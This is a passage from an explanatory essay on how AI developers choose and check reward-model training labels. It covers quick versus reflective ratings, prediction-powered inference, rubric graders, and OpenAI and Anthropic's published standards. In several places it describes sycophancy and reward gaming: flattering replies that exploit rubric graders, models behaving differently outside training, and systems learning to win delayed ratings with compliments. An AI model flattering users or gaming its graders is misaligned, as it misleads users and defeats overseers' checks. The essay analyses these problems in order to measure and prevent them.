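2. Collect quick labels on as many comparisons as the budget allows, recording the rater and the conditions each time.
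3. Pick some of those comparisons at random and collect considered labels on them.
4. Estimate how far the two kinds of label differ for each kind of task.
5. Decide which labels, or what mixture, will train the reward model.
6. Test the trained system against the target on new prompts.

The first step should come before the data, because a developer who has already seen the labels can pick whichever target makes the current model look good. The earlier arguments suggest something like this:

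| Kind of task | Target | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Jokes, greetings and tone | Users' quick judgments | Ratings from real users, some of them long-standing |
| Facts and code | Whether the answer is right | Tests, sources and expert checks |
| Advice someone will act on | Considered judgments | Labels from informed raters, with simulated results where possible |
| How blunt to be, or how often to volunteer criticism | The user's stable second-order preference | A setting that the user chooses and can change |
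| Contested political and moral questions | A decision by representatives | Considered answers, combined by a rule chosen in advance |

### Measuring the gap in an invented case

Suppose a developer has 21,000 comparisons between a flattering reply and a more critical one, each with a quick label. The developer picks 1,000 at random and asks the raters to judge them again after reading the relevant facts and thinking for 20 minutes. In the other 20,000, which have only quick labels, raters chose the flattering reply 62% of the time. In the random 1,000, they chose it 61% of the time in their quick labels but only 44% of the time in their considered ones.

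| | Flattery after reflection | Criticism after reflection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery at first | 360 | 250 | 610 |
| Criticism at first | 80 | 310 | 390 |
| Total | 440 | 560 | 1,000 |

A quarter of the answers moved away from flattery and 8% moved toward it, a net gap of 17 points. Some of the changes are probably random wavering, which should largely cancel out. The standard error of the gap can be found by scoring each move away as −1, each move toward as +1 and everything else as 0. The variance of these scores is 0.33 − 0.17², or 0.301, so the standard error is √(0.301/1,000), or 1.7 points. The true gap is probably between 14 and 20 points.

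This works only if the developer picks the 1,000 at random. Raters who could choose what to revisit would pick the comparisons they had doubts about, and the gap would look larger than it is. Raters may also stick to their first answer to seem consistent, so the developer should give some of the comparisons to people who answer only once, after reflection.

### How much the quick labels add

The developer now wants to estimate the share of all the comparisons in which considered judgments would favor flattery. Statisticians use the term *two-phase sampling* for collecting quick labels on every comparison and considered judgments on only some of them. *Prediction-powered inference* is a recent, related method that uses a few trusted labels to correct an estimate based on many easily obtained predictions. Here the quick labels serve as the predictions.

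The simplest estimate ignores the quick labels and takes the 44% from the random subset. Its standard error is

√(0.44 × 0.56 / 1,000) = 1.6 points

The second estimate, by simple difference, starts from the 62% and subtracts the 17-point gap, which gives 45%. Its standard error combines the uncertainty in the gap with the much smaller uncertainty in the 62%:

√(0.301 / 1,000 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 20,000) = 1.8 points

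Adding 20,000 labels has made the estimate less precise. Averaging the quick labels over all 21,000 comparisons brings the error down to 1.7 points, which is still worse than ignoring them. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), the method can lose precision when the variance of the quick labels is more than twice their covariance with the trusted ones. Here the variance is 0.61 × 0.39, or 0.238, and twice the covariance is 2 × (0.36 − 0.61 × 0.44), or 0.183.

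The remedy is to give the quick labels less weight:

estimate = 44% + w × (62% − 61%)

With w = 0 the quick labels drop out of the formula, and with w = 1 it is the simple difference. *PPI++* (2023) proposes choosing w from the data, which in large samples gives an estimate at least as precise as one from the trusted labels alone.

Regression provides the weight. Of the raters who first picked flattery, 59% picked it again after reflection (360 of 610). Of those who first picked criticism, 21% switched to flattery (80 of 390). The difference between the unrounded shares is 0.385, which is w. The estimate becomes 44.4%, with a standard error of

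√(0.246 × (1 − 0.38²) / 1,000 + 0.385² × 0.236 / 20,000) = 1.5 points

Here 0.246 is the variance of the considered labels, 0.236 is the variance of the 20,000 quick ones, and 0.38 is the correlation between the two kinds of label.

| Method | Share favoring flattery | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Considered labels alone | 44.0% | 1.6 points |
| Simple difference | 45.0% | 1.8 points |
| Regression weight | 44.4% | 1.5 points |

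The improvement is small, about what 160 more considered labels would have achieved. Quick labels add little here because they predict considered ones poorly, partly because some answers moved toward flattery and others away from it. A bias that always runs in the same direction is much easier to correct. If 17% of answers had moved away from flattery and none toward it, the gap would be the same, but the correlation would be 0.71 and the quick labels would help as much as about 900 extra considered ones.

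Suppose a quick label takes 30 seconds and raters earn $30 an hour. The 20,000 labels then cost $5,000. The same money would buy 500 more considered labels at $10 each, which would cut the standard error to 1.3 points. A developer who wanted only this percentage should buy considered labels. Quick labels make more sense if the developer already has them or needs them for training.

All three methods put the considered share below half, which matters more than the exact values. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the quick labels give flattery a reward 0.49 higher than the alternative, and the considered labels give it a reward 0.22 lower. In the idealized two-reply model from the first section, with λ = 0.1, training on the first gap would produce flattery more than 99% of the time, and training on the second would produce it about 10% of the time.

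### Which labels should train the reward model

The overall gap can hide large differences between tasks. Suppose the 1,000 comparisons split like this:

| Task | Comparisons | Quick labels for flattery | Considered labels for flattery | Moved away | Moved toward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 600 | 63% | 33% | 220 | 40 |
| Tone | 400 | 58% | 60% | 30 | 40 |

The gap is 30 points for advice. For tone it is 2.5 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. The developer can train on the quick labels for tone, which were already the target, but not on the raw quick labels for advice.

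Six hundred considered labels are probably too few on their own to train a reward model on advice. The developer can instead use them to predict the considered label from each quick one. Among the advice comparisons, 42% of the raters who first picked flattery kept to it, and 18% of those who first picked criticism switched to flattery. So the developer would replace a quick vote for flattery with a label of 0.42 and a quick vote for criticism with 0.18, where 1 means certain to prefer flattery. Training can use these fractions by weighting the penalty for each possible answer by its probability.

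Both numbers are below one half, so on advice, even a rater who first chose the flattering reply is more likely than not to prefer the other one on reflection. But if the developer used only these two numbers, the reward model would learn little except that flattery is usually worse. A better predictor would also use the text, for example by checking whether the flattering reply leaves out a drawback the user needs to know about. The developer should hold back some considered labels to test the predictor.

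*PPI++* suggests a more direct method, because its formula applies to a training penalty as well as to a percentage:

total = penalty on considered labels + w × (penalty on quick labels in the large set − penalty on quick labels in the random subset)

The two terms in the brackets cancel on average, so the considered judgment remains the target whatever the weight. But this is a result about statistical estimation, and it could fail when training a large reward model, because the formula's total falls when the model fits the subset's quick labels badly. Where the quick and considered answers differ, a flexible model could lower the total without limit by making the score gap ever larger, so fractional labels look safer.

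The weight can also differ between tasks. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* describes later work that gained precision by letting the weight vary between groups of items. In this case, regression would give the quick labels a weight of 0.24 for advice and 0.63 for tone.

### Written rubrics and AI graders

An AI system can also provide cheap labels by grading replies against a written standard, which may be a broad set of principles or a *rubric*, a list of specific criteria with points for each. A rubric for the café plan might give four points for raising the missing rent, three for questioning the sales forecast, two for a practical next step and one for an encouraging tone. The grader marks each criterion, and the total serves as the reward or determines which of two replies is preferred.

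This lets the developer judge carefully once, when writing the rubric, and apply that judgment to millions of replies. If the developer publishes the rubric, outsiders can object to the single point for encouragement.

The rubric's weakness is that it can leave out something important. The reply with the objections earns seven points for raising the rent and the forecast. A reply that calls the plan wonderful, then adds "you may also want to double-check rent and sales," could earn eight because it mentions both problems and sounds encouraging, even though it never tells the owner that the plan doesn't work. A person would notice this quickly, but a grader that only checks whether the reply mentions rent would not. If such replies score well, training will produce more of them.

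A developer can treat the grader's verdicts like the quick labels and check them against a random sample of considered ones. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) applies this kind of correction to text labels made by a language model, and gives the same warning that the ordinary version removes bias but doesn't guarantee more precision. If a grader's verdicts had a correlation of 0.8 with considered labels, 20,000 of them would reduce the standard error in the invented case to about 1.0 point. That would help as much as adding roughly 1,550 considered labels, ten times the benefit of the quick human labels.

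That correlation was measured only on the replies in the sample. As with AI critiques, training favors replies whose faults the grader misses, so the developer has to collect considered labels again for a random sample of the trained system's replies.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they want

Both companies publish standards that put some weight on what users would think later. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic wants its model Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and to avoid sycophancy. They accept only the forms of reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection." For example, relying on Claude for a piece of code is fine if the person doesn't want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their own skills.

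This is close to a considered judgment, but it is hypothetical, because Claude has to predict what the user would endorse, usually within a single conversation. Askell and colleagues try to limit the paternalism this could lead to by telling Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company reorganized on October 29, 2026 around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). In passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI rejects both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what the user really wants. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences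 or a chance to think. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would decide as a decision the user has already made.

One of the new examples concerns something very like a second-order preference. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has asked ChatGPT to stop them ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate dessert. Because of the earlier request, the model should ask once before ordering, but it should place the order if the user confirms. It shouldn't ask at all if the user wants cupcakes for their child's class.

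OpenAI separates style from substance in its approach to sycophancy. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) lists avoiding sycophancy among the model's defaults. Tone can adapt to hints in the conversation, but truthfulness and objectivity change only if someone explicitly asks. OpenAI also said that it intends to optimize replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. The October version keeps the distinction between style and substance. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules because users' feedback and context show what style they like. The model still may not infer that someone wants a slanted answer just because they seem to want to hear one.

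### What is known about the training

None of this shows which labels the companies train on. Anthropic has disclosed more about how its document enters training. In its announcement of the constitution, Anthropic says it uses the text at various stages, and that Claude uses it to produce synthetic training data, including "rankings of possible responses." So at least some of the comparisons available for training come from an AI system applying a written standard. Anthropic asks readers to keep in mind the gap between intention and reality, but the announcement doesn't state how heavily these rankings are weighted relative to human labels, or describe any check of them against what users later thought.

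OpenAI calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation," meaning that it describes the behavior the company wants and not how it trains for it. In its March account, OpenAI gave four reasons why its models fall short of the document:

- Training may lag behind changes to the text.
- It may accidentally teach something that conflicts with the text.
- It can't cover every situation.
- A model may behave well in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

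After the October update, CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that current models still didn't fully reflect the Spec and that OpenAI was exploring new training methods.

The withdrawn GPT-4o update looks like an example of the second reason, since OpenAI's own specification already opposed sycophancy, as *SpecEval* (2025) points out.

OpenAI does publish a test of compliance, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), in which an AI grader scores replies using short rubrics based on the Spec. The test measures how a finished model behaves, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI trains on the same rubrics. It is also only as hard as its cases. Mowshowitz complains that many examples in the October Spec have obvious answers and don't teach anyone how to handle hard cases. The chocolate dessert example is easier than the earlier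 case of a user who chose a blunt assistant and then wants only encouragement.

The public has had some say in the standard itself. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people about how its models should behave (*Collective alignment*, 2025). They largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI changed parts of it where they didn't. But someone who agrees that an assistant shouldn't flatter people can still give a thumbs-up when it flatters them.

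Judging a developer's choice of target therefore takes more than the published document. It would help if the developer also disclosed the conditions under which raters answered, the share of labels from each source, the weight of each signal in training, and how well any AI grader agrees with people who have had time to think.

### Checks on the trained system

The most direct test is to have raters compare the new system's replies with the old one's on fresh prompts, using the kind of judgment chosen as the target. If advice is supposed to satisfy considered judgments, informed raters should judge it after reflection and without knowing which system wrote which reply. The developer needs about 800 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%.

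Four further checks each reveal a fault that this comparison can miss.

| Check | Fault it reveals | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Users rate the same reply again weeks later | Replies that please at first and disappoint afterwards | People forget what they read, or blame the advice for bad luck |
| Rates of regret and reversal, such as returned purchases | Advice that people followed and wished they hadn't | Advice to do nothing leaves little to reverse |
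| Ratings by people who haven't used the system | A system that has changed what its users like | Outsiders know less about the user's situation |
| Separate results for each kind of task | Gains on easy tasks that hide losses on important ones | Small groups give noisy results |

For the first two, the developer should assign users to the old or new system at random. People regret some decisions whatever advice they get, so a regret rate of 12% has to be compared with the old system's rate, which might have been 9% or 15%. The delay should also suit the task. A shopper may know within days whether a television was a good buy, while a café owner may need a year.

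Outsiders' ratings are most informative when compared with users' own. If long-standing users like the new system's tone and outsiders find it cloying, the users may have learned to enjoy it, or they may understand it better. Such a gap is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

Separating results by task type can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the new system wins 58% of comparisons on everyday requests, which make up 80% of the test, and 43% on business and medical advice, which make up the rest. Its overall win rate is 55%, and a developer who looked only at the overall rate would release a system that gives worse advice where mistakes do the most harm.

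A check also loses much of its value once it becomes a training signal. If the developer trains on ratings collected after 30 days, the system may learn to do whatever earns a good rating at that point, including giving a well-timed compliment. At least one measure should stay out of training, unlike the thumbs ratings in OpenAI's A/B test, which were also used for training.

### Cost, privacy and missing answers

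At 20 minutes each, the 1,000 considered labels in the invented case take about 333 hours. An 800-comparison test takes another 267 hours, or about $8,000 at the same pay. Testing five kinds of task separately would cost $40,000, and the developer would have to repeat the tests for each major update. It seems right to spend most of that money testing advice about health, money and relationships, and to test small samples of other tasks occasionally to catch surprises.

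Delayed ratings also reduce users' privacy. To ask someone in June about advice they received in May, the developer has to keep a link between that person and the conversation, which may mention a pregnancy or a debt. The developer should ask for consent at the start, delete the link after the follow-up, and let users reread the reply in their own chat history so that no employee needs to see it. It could instead recruit volunteers and give them prompts written for the study, but then the advice wouldn't affect a real decision, such as whether to sign a lease.

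Relying on consent introduces another bias, because people will be most reluctant to share conversations about illness or divorce, which are among the cases where a later judgment matters most. The follow-up can also be unkind, since someone whose café has closed may not want to be asked whether they regret opening it.

Many people won't answer. Suppose the developer gives 1,000 users advice and writes to them a month later, and 400 reply, of whom 40 regret following it. The regret rate is 10% among those who replied, but among all 1,000 it could be anything from 4%, if none of the others regret it, to 64%, if they all do. Assuming that the users who didn't reply resemble those who did is risky, because people who were badly advised may have stopped using the product.

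The developer can narrow this range by sampling again. It picks 100 of the 600 silent users at random and makes a serious effort to reach them, with phone calls and payment. If all 100 answer and 20 regret the advice, the estimate for the 600 is 20%, and the overall rate is

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%

with a standard error of about 2.5 points. In practice some of the 100 will never answer either, so the developer should report how many did. It should also compare how many users each system lost, since a system that drives away the people it disappoints will get better ratings from those who stay.
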